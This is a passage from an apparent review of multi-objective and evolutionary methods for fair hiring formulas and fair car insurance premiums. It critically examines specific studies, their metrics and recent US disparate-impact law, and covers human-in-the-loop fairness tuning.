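| Equal weights | 1; 5.37 | 1; 5.54 | 1; 1.68 |
| BiGE | 2; 6.04 | 3; 6.67 | 4; 2.06 |
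| TriGE | 14; 6.69 | 13; 7.72 | 19; 2.77 |
| Experts | 20; 6.93 | 5; 7.27 | 5; 2.12 |
| NSGA-III | 34; 7.14 | 18; 8.05 | 18; 2.86 |
| MOEA/D | 63; 7.36 | 32; 8.07 | 80; 3.05 |
| NSGA-II | 153; 7.68 | 66; 8.69 | 141; 3.27 |
| SPEA2-SDE | 153; 7.68 | 66; 8.69 | 250; 3.37 |

Other researchers designed the evolutionary methods BiGE, MOEA/D and SPEA2-SDE for problems with several or many objectives, and TriGE is Geden and Andrews' variant of BiGE. The best search outscored the experts on the sales data (7.68 to 6.93), the leadership data (8.69 to 7.27) and the banking data (3.37 to 2.12).

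These margins depend heavily on how many formulas each method returned. On the sales and leadership data, ranking the eight methods by number of formulas gives the same order as ranking them by hypervolume, and on the banking data only NSGA-III and TriGE swap places. The experts also rank where their number of formulas would place them. A larger count is partly a sign of a better search, since a weak search finds few good formulas, but the experts chose how many to keep when they picked their five or twenty from a larger pool.

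The experts' formulas were also more likely than the evolved ones to be on the combined Pareto front of all the methods. On the sales data, an average of 10.6 of the experts' 20 formulas (53%) were on it, compared with 19% of SPEA2-SDE's. The figures were 34% and 24% for leadership and 30% and 26% for banking. It is easy for a formula to be on this front when there are six to eight objectives, and even the equal-weights formula was on it in two to four of the ten splits.

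The experts' one advantage was that they had built their formulas on the full data, including the people in the test sets. But they built them while setting up live hiring systems and did not know about the study, so they were not trying to do well on its objectives.

For a more even comparison, Geden and Andrews took as many SPEA2-SDE formulas as the experts had, choosing those with the best average rank across the objectives, and compared the averages of the two sets. The evolved formulas were clearly fairer and predicted performance about as well or better. This is the best evidence for the search, but Geden and Andrews show it only in a plot and don't specify whether the ranks came from the training or the test data. Choosing on test data would favour the evolved formulas. Half or nearly half of the objectives in the ranking were fairness objectives, so the selection itself favoured fair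 formulas.

The hypervolume figures are hard to interpret even as percentages. Geden and Andrews set the reference point at 1.5 for each fairness objective and 1 for each performance objective. If no objective can go below zero, the largest possible hypervolume with three objectives of each kind is $1.5^3 \times 1^3 = 3.375$, well below the published 7.68 and 8.69. Either some objective can be negative or the calculation used a different reference point.

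### Why NSGA-II kept up

NSGA-II matched SPEA2-SDE on two datasets and beat NSGA-III on all three, although it would be expected to struggle with six objectives. Geden and Andrews suggest correlated objectives as one reason. They also point out that NSGA-II and SPEA2-SDE both rely on dominance, and that the experts' limits on the weights leave little room for the two to differ.

The room is in fact tiny. Dividing a total weight of 1 into steps of 0.05 among five activities gives

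$$\binom{24}{4} = 10{,}626$$

possible formulas, and six activities give 53,130. With 300 formulas per generation and up to 800 generations, a search could score 240,000. A program could simply have scored every possible formula and found the exact front on the training data, with no evolution at all. NSGA-II and SPEA2-SDE probably found nearly all of it on the sales and leadership data. On the banking data, which had more objectives and five times as many possible formulas, NSGA-II fell slightly behind.

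The second experiment is large enough to need evolutionary search. Geden and Andrews split the personality and judgement scores in the sales data into their parts, which made 16 features, and allowed steps of 0.01, giving more than $10^{17}$ possible formulas. NSGA-II reached a hypervolume of 8.47, up from 7.68, and SPEA2-SDE reached 8.31. But the equal-weights formula improved by about the same proportion, from 5.37 to 5.95, so the gain may come from the more detailed scores rather than a better search. On the other two datasets, the looser limits made the results worse. The search mostly gave the personality parts a weight of 0.01, and together these small weights took up too much of the total. Weights of zero would have avoided this, and the published constraints allow them.

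### From employees to applicants

The data cover only current employees, because employers have no performance ratings for applicants. These employees have already passed a selection process. If that process removed low scorers, the gap between groups' scores is probably narrower among employees than among applicants, so a formula that passes the four-fifths rule on one population can fail on the other. Geden and Andrews acknowledge that the two populations may differ. Fairness gains can also shrink when a formula is applied to new people from the same population.

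The ratings are managers' opinions, so a formula that predicts them well also reproduces any bias in them. The search checked only three groups because the others had too few members. It did not check combinations such as Black women.

Both researchers worked for Modern Hire, an American hiring-assessment company with a commercial interest in showing that algorithms can be used to hire fairly and legally. An independent replication on applicants would therefore be useful, especially because the clearest advantage over the experts appears in a single plot.

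### Legal compliance in 2026

Geden and Andrews describe their method as legally compliant because no formula uses a protected attribute, which avoids disparate treatment, and every formula meets the four-fifths rule on the training data, which is supposed to avoid adverse impact. The claim about adverse impact was too strong even in 2021, because the rule applies to real applicants. The test may not have been demanding either. The equal-weights formula has a count of exactly 1 on every dataset, so it either passed in all thirty splits or was not checked.

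Since then, the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for the rule. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes alone, which pushes them to make decisions based on race. They also argued that aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and that an employer needs only a rational business reason for using them.

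Other agencies followed. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The Labor Department rescinded the contractor regulations that included them, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. In July, the National Law Review had reported a planned effective date of January 2027.

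Title VII has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the DOJ's June opinion binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue an employer that drops the four-fifths check.

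An employer that keeps the check or uses an evolutionary search now also risks liability for disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Geden and Andrews' search chooses weights partly for their effect on Black and Latinx people, so on this view it could count as disparate treatment even though no formula contains race. The opinion relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A court might treat a search differently because it sets the weights before anyone applies, so no applicant loses a result they have already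 earned.

A Pareto front could matter most at the third step of a claim. Geden and Andrews criticise rational weighting because it cannot guarantee that no fairer and equally predictive formula exists. A complete front could show whether one exists among formulas of the same kind. This would help the employer if its formula is on the front, and a rejected applicant if it is not. But the Office of Legal Counsel would require the applicant to prove that the alternative works just as well, and would not accept one whose effectiveness is reasonably debatable. With about 113 people in each leadership test set, small differences in predicted performance would be easy to dispute.

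## Setting insurance premiums under four criteria

A hiring formula determines who gets an offer, whereas a car insurer mostly decides how much each customer pays. Boonen and colleagues appear to have published the only evolutionary search for fair premiums. Evolutionary studies that use lending data, such as German Credit, predict who will repay but do not set an interest rate.

### Why premiums need different criteria

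Huang and Xin point out in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that researchers designed most fairness criteria for yes-or-no problems. Insurers can often lawfully charge people different premiums because some will probably have higher claims. Actuaries call a premium actuarially fair when it equals the customer's expected claims.

Nobody observes a policyholder's expected cost. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an insurer sees only the year's actual claims, which depend heavily on luck. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, treat this as a basic difference between insurance and the usual fairness problems. The difference makes equal opportunity awkward to apply to premiums. Most drivers have no claims in a given year, so the criterion mainly requires claim-free men and claim-free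 women to pay the same on average. If men have more accidents, claim-free men are still a worse risk for next year than claim-free women.

Demographic parity has a different drawback. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men and women, and insuring each man costs €500 a year and each woman €300. Charging everyone €400 gives equal averages, but each woman pays €100 towards the men's claims, which actuaries call a cross-subsidy. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026), a study of two French car insurance datasets, found that equalising prices removes the price gap between men and women but widens the gap in markups over cost. In the example, the markup goes from zero for everyone to €100 for women and minus €100 for men.

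Some people think cross-subsidies are the purpose of insurance, and others think they are unfair. They can also be unstable. If a rival insurer charges women €300, the women switch to it, and the first insurer collects €400 from each man and pays out €500. This is adverse selection, in which a price attracts customers who cost more than they pay. A law that binds every insurer prevents that switch, though women could still buy less cover.

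Denuit and colleagues propose a criterion that avoids the subsidy. A premium $\pi$ is multicalibrated if, among people who pay the same amount $p$ and have the same value $s$ of the sensitive attribute, average claims $Y$ equal the premium:

$$E(Y \mid \pi = p, S = s) = p$$

The flat €400 premium fails this criterion because women who pay it have average claims of €300. Under the criterion, each sex's average premium equals its average claims. If women's and men's average claims differ, their average premiums must differ too, which rules out demographic parity.

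### What European law requires

In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception that had let insurers price by gender. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may not let gender change an individual's premium or benefits in new contracts from 21 December 2012. They may still use a factor that correlates with gender if it is a true risk factor in its own right. For example, car insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight.

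The rule therefore requires the same price for a man and a woman who are alike in every other rating factor. It allows average premiums for men and women to differ, so it does not require demographic parity. Before the change, women usually paid less than men for car insurance, as the British government noted in *New rules for insurance*, so a move towards equal prices generally raises women's premiums relative to men's.

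Insurers may still collect gender and use it for internal risk assessment, and many fairness methods need it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that computing a discrimination-free premium typically requires the sensitive attribute, but Boonen's team reports that many European insurers have stopped collecting gender.

### The data and the single models

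Boonen and colleagues used two French motor insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The first has 100,000 third-party liability policies, and the researchers modelled only claims for material damage. The second has 17,001 policies with total claim amounts from 2003 and 2004. The models predict the pure premium, which is the expected cost of claims before expenses and profit.

They built most of their models as either generalised linear models (GLMs) or XGBoost models, and compared six designs of each type. A GLM is the traditional actuarial formula, in which each feature raises or lowers the premium smoothly. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

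The best-estimate model uses every feature, including gender. The unawareness model leaves gender out and changes nothing else.

The orthogonal model removes the part of each feature that gender predicts. If men's cars are worth €16,000 on average and women's €12,000, a man's €17,000 car and a woman's €13,000 car both enter the model as €1,000 above the average for the owner's gender.

The discrimination-free model prices each customer twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and averages the two prices, weighted by the shares of men and women among the customers. The barycentre model averages a customer's price with the price at the same rank in the other group. For example, it matches a woman who pays more than 70% of women with a man who pays more than 70% of men.

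The synthetic control model changes the claims in the training data. For each policyholder, it builds a weighted mix of similar people of the other gender and averages the policyholder's actual claims with theirs. For example, a man with €600 of claims whose matched women had a weighted average of €200 enters the training data with €400. Analysts normally check such a mix on data from before some event, such as a new law. Gender has no such earlier period, so Boonen's team had to assume that the matches were good.

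The orthogonal model had the most equal average premiums for men and women. Boonen and colleagues infer from this that the gap in the best-estimate model came mainly from discrimination and not from real differences in risk. That does not follow, because removing gender from every feature brings the averages closer whether or not men cost more to insure.

### The four measures

The first measure is the root mean square error (RMSE) between premiums and actual claims, which gives the most weight to large errors. The second is the ratio of women's average premium to men's.

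The third criterion, the local Lipschitz constant, measures individual fairness. For each policyholder, the program finds the nearest neighbour on features other than gender and divides the difference between their premiums by the distance between them. The distance runs from 0 for identical people to 1 for people who differ as much as possible on every feature. The constant is the 95th percentile of these ratios. At a value of 1,300, 95% of policyholders with a neighbour at distance 0.01 would pay within about €13 of that neighbour.

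The fourth criterion is the median treatment effect, a proxy for counterfactual fairness. A causal forest sorts people into groups with similar features and compares the average premiums of women and men in each group. The measure is the median of these differences, and 0 is best. The median can be 0 even when women and men are charged differently, for example if women's premiums are €50 higher than men's in half the groups and €50 lower in the other half. Boonen and colleagues therefore plotted the whole distribution of differences for the single models. The synthetic control model's differences were the most tightly bunched around 0.

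All four criteria are hard to translate into consequences for customers. *A Scalable toolbox working paper* (2025) criticizes standard fairness metrics for using abstract units and recommends reporting effects in "dollars and people" instead.

### Evolving a blend of two models

No single model was best on everything, so Boonen's team combined the orthogonal model, chosen for its equal average premiums, with the synthetic control model, chosen for its individual and counterfactual fairness. A small neural network blends their premiums and can weight them differently for different customers.

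NSGA-II sets the weights of this network. Each candidate is a complete list of weights. The program scores each one on all four measures, then sorts and breeds the candidates in the usual way. The search ran 50 candidates for 25 generations (about 1,250 networks) on the larger dataset and 120 candidates for 50 generations (about 6,000) on the smaller one. The crossover rate was 90% for both, and the mutation rate was 10% on the larger dataset and 20% on the smaller. The researchers chose these settings based on hypervolume and running time in pilot runs on validation data. The larger dataset got the shorter search, probably because each candidate has to price every policy.

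A plain average of the two models would be much simpler. Boonen and colleagues reject it because it gives both models the same influence on every customer, but they do not report how well it performs. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fixed mix would need about 82% weight on the orthogonal model to match the blend's premium ratio, assuming that the two models' premiums are similar overall. Its median gender effect would probably be around minus €5, compared with minus €1 for the blend. Varying the mix therefore seems to help, although medians do not combine exactly.

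Boonen and colleagues left the best-estimate model out of the blend because it needs the customer's gender to set a price. They say the two models they chose do not need it, but the published formula for the orthogonal model suggests that it does. Adjusting a new customer's features means subtracting the men's average or the women's, depending on the customer's gender. With the car values above, a €14,000 car counts as €2,000 below average for a man and €2,000 above average for a woman, so two otherwise identical customers could pay different premiums, which would break the European rule. The insurer could use the unadjusted features instead, but the model was trained on adjusted ones. An insurer would need to resolve this before using the blend.

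### What the blend achieved

The table gives the XGBoost results on the larger dataset, the only results Boonen and colleagues publish as numbers. A negative gender effect means that women pay less than similar men.

| Model | RMSE | Women's premium as a ratio of men's | Local Lipschitz constant | Median gender effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 459.10 | 0.743 | 1,397.6 | −19.96 |
| Unawareness | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1,399.9 | 1.14 |
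| Orthogonal | 465.78 | 0.946 | 1,391.3 | −6.17 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1,362.8 | 1.25 |
| Barycentre | 461.32 | 0.889 | 1,367.6 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 0.886 | 1,316.1 | 0.10 |
| Evolved blend | 462.71 | 0.936 | 1,272.5 | −1.04 |

Compared with the best-estimate model, the blend raises RMSE by 0.8% and the premium ratio from 0.743 to 0.936. Women pay about 6% less than men on average, instead of about 26% less.

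An increase of 0.8% sounds negligible, but most of the RMSE comes from accidents that no model can predict. If the best-estimate premiums were exactly right, the typical difference between them and the blend's premiums would be

$$\sqrt{462.71^2 - 459.10^2} \approx 58$$

or about €58 a year per customer. The best-estimate premiums are not exactly right, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a change that matters to customers can almost disappear in the RMSE.

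Dropping gender, which European insurers have to do anyway, accounts for 3.27 of the 3.61 points of extra RMSE. For them, the relevant baseline for the blend is therefore the unawareness model, which omits gender. The blend's RMSE is 0.07% higher, its premium ratio is closer to parity (0.936 against 0.892) and its Lipschitz constant is 9% lower. Their median gender effects are about equally far from zero.

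Boonen and colleagues conclude that the blend outperforms the single models overall, but it Pareto-dominates none of them. The best-estimate, unawareness, discrimination-free and barycentre models are more accurate than the blend, the orthogonal model has a better premium ratio, and the synthetic control model has a median effect closer to zero. No single model dominates the blend either, because the blend has the lowest Lipschitz constant. None of the seven models dominates any other, which is not surprising with four criteria.

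Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The blend is more accurate than the synthetic control model by only 0.19, or 0.04%. Boonen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether another search would give the same ranking. They also do not say whether the figures in the table come from policies that were not used to train the models. For the other dataset and the GLM versions, they compare the blend with the single models only by rank on each measure, so readers cannot tell how large the differences are.

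The barycentre model's row in the table looks wrong. The model's formula mixes the same two price distributions in the same proportions for men and women, so both groups should have the same average premium. The ratio should be 1, or very close to it on new data, but the table gives 0.889. Either the program departed from the published formula or the table has an error. A barycentre model that worked as described would have the best ratio in the table, probably with some loss of accuracy.

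### Choosing with TOPSIS

The search returned a whole front of blends, and the researchers picked one with TOPSIS, a method that Hwang and Yoon published in 1981. The program scales each measure, multiplies it by a weight, and notes the best and worst values that any model reaches. The best values together define an ideal point and the worst values an anti-ideal point. If $D^+$ is a model's distance from the ideal and $D^-$ its distance from the anti-ideal, its closeness is

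$$C = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

and the model with the highest $C$ wins. The weights were 0.3 each for accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness, and 0.1 for counterfactual fairness. Boonen and colleagues present such weights as a way for regulators and insurers to state their priorities, but they do not explain this choice or try any other.

The way TOPSIS scales scores can matter more than the weights. It divides each score by the square root of the sum of squares of all the models' scores on that measure. If group fairness is scored by the distance of the ratio from 1 and counterfactual fairness by the distance of the median effect from 0, scaled RMSE for the seven models in the table runs only from 0.375 to 0.381, because their RMSEs are similar. Scaled counterfactual unfairness runs from 0.004 to 0.927. Even with a weight of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.1 for counterfactual fairness,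 the full range of accuracy counts for about one fifty-sixth as much as the full range of counterfactual fairness.

With the published weights, this formula ranks the blend first of the seven. It still ranks the blend first if accuracy gets a weight of 0.9 and the rest is split among the other three measures, even though four of the models are more accurate than the blend. An insurer that set such a weight would reasonably expect one of those four to rank first.

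The formula also gives too high a score to the model on the front that seems to charge everyone the same premium. If such a model had an RMSE of 500, far worse than any model in the table, and perfect scores on the three fairness measures, adding it to the seven models would give it a closeness of 0.97, compared with 0.61 for the blend. Boonen and colleagues found models that seemed to charge uniform premiums on both XGBoost fronts and on the GLM front for the smaller dataset, but did not choose them. They probably rescaled the scores first or removed the uniform models, but they don't report which.

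The weights work as expected under a different scaling. If the best of the seven models on each measure scores 0 and the worst scores 1, the blend again has the lowest weighted sum under the published weights. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and the rest split equally among the other measures, the best-estimate model has the lowest sum. The blend is a reasonable compromise for someone who cares about the first three measures equally, but calling it balanced is uninformative without stating those priorities and the scaling.

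### Who pays more

Because the ratio of average premiums does not show which women pay more, Boonen and colleagues subtracted the best-estimate premium from each fairer model's premium for men and women of different ages. On the larger dataset, young women paid more than their expected cost and young men paid less. In the unawareness, discrimination-free, barycentre and synthetic control models, the shift was large enough to reverse the original order of risk. The researchers suggest that the data contain many elderly women, who raise the average risk for women, so young women subsidise both older women and men.

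On the smaller dataset, by contrast, only the orthogonal model made young women subsidise young men. In the other models, younger people mostly subsidised older people of the same gender, and the gap in average premiums between men and women largely remained. A developer therefore cannot tell from the method alone which groups will subsidise others.

The effect of removing gender is also less clear than the paper's text suggests. Boonen and colleagues write that on the larger dataset, removing gender moves the premium ratio from below 1 to above 1 because the model uses age as a substitute, but the ratio without gender in their table is 0.892. The reversal may have occurred in the GLM version, for which they publish a chart but no numbers. They also describe the XGBoost model without gender as particularly unfair to similar individuals, but its Lipschitz constant is only 0.2% higher than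 that of the best-estimate model.

### Who switches insurer

To study adverse selection, the researchers imagined customers choosing between two price lists, one from the unawareness model and one from a more elaborate fair model. They sorted policyholders by the ratio of the two prices. Someone who would pay €450 under the first list and €400 under the second has a ratio of 1.125 and a reason to switch. The researchers then compared the actual claims of those who would gain most from switching with the claims of those who would lose most.

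The fair GLMs tended to attract customers who cost less to insure and put off those who cost more, which is good for the insurer. The fair XGBoost models tended to attract customers who cost more, despite XGBoost's greater accuracy. Huang and Xin also found, on French car insurance data, that some fairer models attracted more low-risk drivers and fewer high-risk ones. Fairer pricing therefore does not always lead to adverse selection, and the effect depends on the kind of model.

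The comparison assumes that people choose on price alone and that only these two lists exist. Boonen and colleagues compared three single models with the unawareness model in this way, but they did not test the blend. Since the blend in the table combines two XGBoost models, an insurer would want to know whether it also attracts expensive customers.

This also does not settle the choice between GLMs and newer methods. Boonen's team found XGBoost more accurate but less fair. But *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models* (2026), a benchmark on two motor insurance datasets, found that the GLM did significantly worse than machine learning on most measures of pricing and discrimination taken together, though no single machine learning model was best on both.

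### Fair premiums without evolution

Other researchers set fair premiums with gradients, constraints or altered training rules. Most of these methods handle one or two kinds of fairness, and each run produces one set of premiums instead of a Pareto front.

Boonen and colleagues search for a fair estimate of cost, but an insurer then adds a margin that depends on how likely the customer is to accept the quote. Grari and Detyniecki (2024), who work for the insurer AXA, argue in *OptiGrad* that adding this margin can bring back the unfairness removed from the cost estimate. They therefore apply fairness criteria to the final price.

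The method trains a model to multiply each customer's expected cost by a factor between 1.2 and 1.6, maximising profit while keeping enough customers. A second pair of neural networks searches for any relationship between the price and the protected attribute, and the pricing model is penalised whenever they find one. The measure of dependence ranges from 0, where price and attribute are unrelated, to 1, where one determines the other.

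The method was tested on 46,129 insurance quotes, partly synthetic. With the strongest fairness setting, the dependence of price on age fell from 0.15 to 0.07 in the training data and from 0.16 to 0.09 in the test data. The dependence on employment status fell from 0.14 to 0.06 in the training data and from 0.13 to 0.07 in the test data. The trade-off between profit and the share of customers who accept a quote stayed about the same, except at the strongest setting. The method can handle a continuous attribute such as age, for which a ratio of two averages does not work. But every part of it must have gradients, including the models of cost and customer behaviour, so it could not use XGBoost for those models. It also could not use a measure that changes in jumps, such as the median gender effect.

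*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) requires that, among customers who are alike except for the protected attribute, the lowest premium be at least a share $\alpha$ of the highest. At $\alpha = 1$ they all pay the same, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 each pays their own expected cost. Suppose again that there are equal numbers of men and women, that men cost €500 and women €300, and that $\alpha$ is 0.8. The most accurate premiums that meet this requirement are then about €451 for men and €361 for women.

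The method also requires the premiums in each such group of customers to cover the group's expected claims. Those two premiums average €406, which covers the cost of €400. Boonen and colleagues do not require this, and RMSE is a weak substitute. If the best-estimate premiums covered claims exactly, cutting every premium by €10 would raise the RMSE only from 459.10 to about 459.21, but the insurer would lose €1 million over 100,000 policies.

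On American health insurance data with gender as the protected attribute, the mean squared error was 10.41 for every tested $\alpha$ up to 0.6, then 10.70 at 0.8 and 17.03 at 0.99. The fairness limit does not reduce accuracy until it is tighter than the differences already in the premiums. On simulated data with a larger gender gap, the error doubled between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ and was almost eight times as high at 0.99 as at 0.4. The loss of accuracy therefore depends mostly on how much the groups differ in cost, and an insurer can plot it for its own customers before choosing $\alpha$.

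Zhang, Liu and Shi also tested the discrimination-free price that Boonen's team used as one of its single models. That price had an error of 18.48 on the health data and collected slightly too little to cover claims, while their own method collected enough on average at every setting. Any $\alpha$ below 1 lets gender affect an individual's premium, so only the strictest setting, $\alpha = 1$, would be lawful for gender in Europe. The researchers have American states in mind, where the rules vary.

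*A Multi-Criteria Fair Gaussian Regressor for Insurance Premium* (Jamotton and Hainaut, 2026) presents the closest non-evolutionary method to the four-criteria search. It uses a Gaussian process, a model that bases each prediction on similar customers, to predict how often a customer will claim. The method changes how the model measures similarity to improve individual fairness, and adds linear constraints to the predictions to obtain demographic parity. One model can therefore satisfy both kinds of criteria, and Jamotton and Hainaut use it to study how the criteria interact and how much they reduce actuarial fairness.

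Simon, Denuit and Trufin (2026), in *DPTree and DPForest*, build demographic parity into trees by changing the rule that decides where each tree splits. A tree-based method like this, or the Gaussian process, could replace one of the single models in an evolved blend. A search that started from models with several fairness criteria already built in might have less unfairness to correct.

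## Bringing people into the choice of model

Boonen and colleagues chose the TOPSIS weights for their insurance premiums themselves. Other researchers ask someone else to set weights before the search, steer the search while it runs, or choose a model from the finished Pareto front. People who decide later know more about how much performance they must give up for fairness.

### Setting weights before the search

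A person who sets weights beforehand has to decide how much fairness matters without seeing how much utility it would sacrifice. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) tries to make this easier by asking the person to compare two criteria at a time. If the person rates utility 9 against each of two fairness measures, and rates the two measures as equal, utility gets a weight of 9/(9+1+1), or 0.82, and each fairness measure gets 0.09. The method then looks for the cut-offs for young and older applicants that give the best weighted total.

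With those weights, the utility was $130 and the parity gap 0.06. When parity got the weight of 0.82 instead, the gap closed, but utility fell to $40 and the other fairness measure, an odds-based one, worsened from 0.11 to 0.14. Someone who rates parity far above utility may not have meant to give up $90 of the $130 to close a gap of 0.06. Nobody has checked this, because the ratings are only examples and the paper leaves tests with users to future work.

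*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) lets stakeholders assign weights to accuracy and eight fairness measures. It uses gradient-based training, not evolutionary search. A developer can trace the trade-offs by repeating the training with many different weights, but stakeholders then choose from a set of finished models rather than setting the weights beforehand.

### Steering the search while it runs

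The closest test of people guiding an evolutionary search concerned the readability of formulas and did not measure fairness. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, studied a genetic programming system whose objectives are accuracy and a small neural network's estimate of how readable the user would find a formula. During the search, the user repeatedly compares two formulas and picks the one that is easier to interpret, and the network learns from these choices.

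Nadizar and colleagues tried this with 42 computer science and engineering students, who spent about ten minutes on each of two datasets. The students then compared formulas from their own search with similarly accurate formulas from a search that used a standard measure of readability, without knowing which was which. On average, they preferred those from the standard search. The researchers think the students gave too little feedback. They answered only about 50 questions per search, and the network often predicted their preferences wrongly. In an earlier study of the same system, users gave about 100 answers and tended to prefer the personalised formulas, but that version also described formulas to the network more simply.

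This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fit a search to one person's idea of fairness. Collecting 50 good answers about fairness would take much longer than collecting 50 about formula length. A student can see at a glance which of two formulas is shorter, but comparing two models' fairness requires looking at how each one treats hundreds of people.

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) lets people guide the search by writing rules. For example, a rule might require the program to correct bias in the data before it rescales the features. The search then skips every candidate that breaks the rule. After each round, the program looks for patterns in the results and suggests new rules, which people can accept, change or reject.

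HAMLET4Fairness uses Bayesian optimisation rather than evolutionary search. It builds a statistical model of how settings affect the scores and uses that model to pick the next settings to try. In the tests, the program automatically accepted every suggested rule that passed fixed thresholds, so people made no decisions between rounds. Searches that combined starting rules with suggested ones had the largest hypervolume on Adult income and COMPAS, while on German Credit all the versions did about equally well. The starting rules helped most in the first ten minutes of an hour-long search. This is evidence that prior knowledge speeds up a search, but the tests did not show whether people who argue over rules end up with a fairer model.

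Researchers at Glasgow and Fujitsu involved ordinary people in making a model fairer, though again without evolutionary search. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, designed a prototype with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, then tested it with 388 others. Users could see why a model had accepted or rejected a loan application and change how much each feature counted. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, note that the earlier study found an improvement on only one fairness measure, for one feature that the law does not protect.

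Taka and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a harder problem, with a larger dataset and more measures. In their first study, 58 people spent 20 minutes marking loan decisions as fair or unfair. The researchers reversed each decision marked unfair and added it to the training data. Retraining on everybody's "unfair" marks raised the parity ratio used in the four-fifths rule from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, 0.65 to 0.68 for marital status and 0.46 to 0.47 for age. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points. The gains were small, and the age ratio was still far below the required 0.8.

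In the second study, 66 people could watch two group fairness measures change as the model retrained on their feedback. Afterwards the researchers combined everyone's feedback in one model, using either the "unfair" marks alone or both the marks and people's changes to the feature weights.

| | Before feedback | "Unfair" marks only | Marks and feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
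| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The feedback mostly widened the gaps between groups, even though people could see the fairness measures. Taka and colleagues write that the gender ratio stayed above 0.8, but their table gives 0.78 for the version with feature weights. That model would fail the four-fifths rule, which the original model passed.

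The participants may not have been trying to close those gaps. When asked what fairness means in lending, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, and 25 chose avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups. Many also changed the weight of features that no fairness law mentions, such as income and car ownership. So the model may have moved closer to what some of them meant by fairness even though the parity ratio got worse. But the study also had practical problems. Participants were short of time, and everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many marked the same ones, sometimes with opposite verdicts.

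### Choosing from a finished front

Robertson and colleagues' ManyFairHPO framework leaves the choice of model until after the search. NSGA-III first searches a model's settings using five objectives. People then study the front, decide which fairness measures matter and look for harm that could follow from neglecting one of them. Finally, they agree on the weights that select a model.

The objectives are the F1 score, the parity gap, the equal-opportunity gap, the average of the two equalised-odds gaps, and a measure of individual fairness. The last is meant to count how often similar people get different predictions, where two people are similar if they have the same true outcome. But the published formula multiplies the difference between two people's true outcomes by the difference between their predictions, so it appears to penalise a model for accepting a qualified person and rejecting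 an unqualified one. The researchers' discussion of the results fits their description of the measure and not the formula, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

To help people see which measures conflict, Robertson and colleagues define the contrast between two fairness measures $f_i$ and $f_j$:

$$C(f_i, f_j) = H_j(P_j) - H_j(P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the front from a search that optimises F1 and $f_i$, $P_j$ is the front from a search that optimises F1 and $f_j$, and $H_j$ is the hypervolume of a front when scored on F1 and $f_j$. Suppose a search for parity reaches a hypervolume of 0.80 when scored on F1 and parity, and a search for equal opportunity reaches 0.60 on the same scale. The contrast of equal opportunity with respect to parity is then 0.20, so a developer who considered only equal opportunity would miss considerably better trade-offs between F1 and parity. Contrast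 depends on the order of the two measures, because optimising for equal opportunity might also give nearly the best parity even if optimising for parity does not do the same for equal opportunity.

With random forests on Adult income, individual fairness and equal opportunity had a contrast of 0.337. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the two searches found quite different models, and the five-objective search found models in between. The conflicts varied a lot between datasets, so a developer can't look them up in a general table.

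Some contrasts were negative, which is a reason to be careful with the others. If both searches found the true front, contrast could never be below zero, because no model can beat the best available trade-offs between F1 and $f_j$. But on COMPAS with random forests, searching for parity gave a contrast of −0.171 with respect to equal opportunity, so it found better trade-offs for equal opportunity than the search that optimised equal opportunity directly. Robertson and colleagues trace this to a single model that was fairer on all four measures, and suggest that optimising several measures together can reach models that a search with one fairness measure cannot. However, the direct search was choosing from the same settings, so it could have found that model but didn't. An error of 0.17 is about as large as several of the conflicts that the researchers interpret.

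### How well the search did

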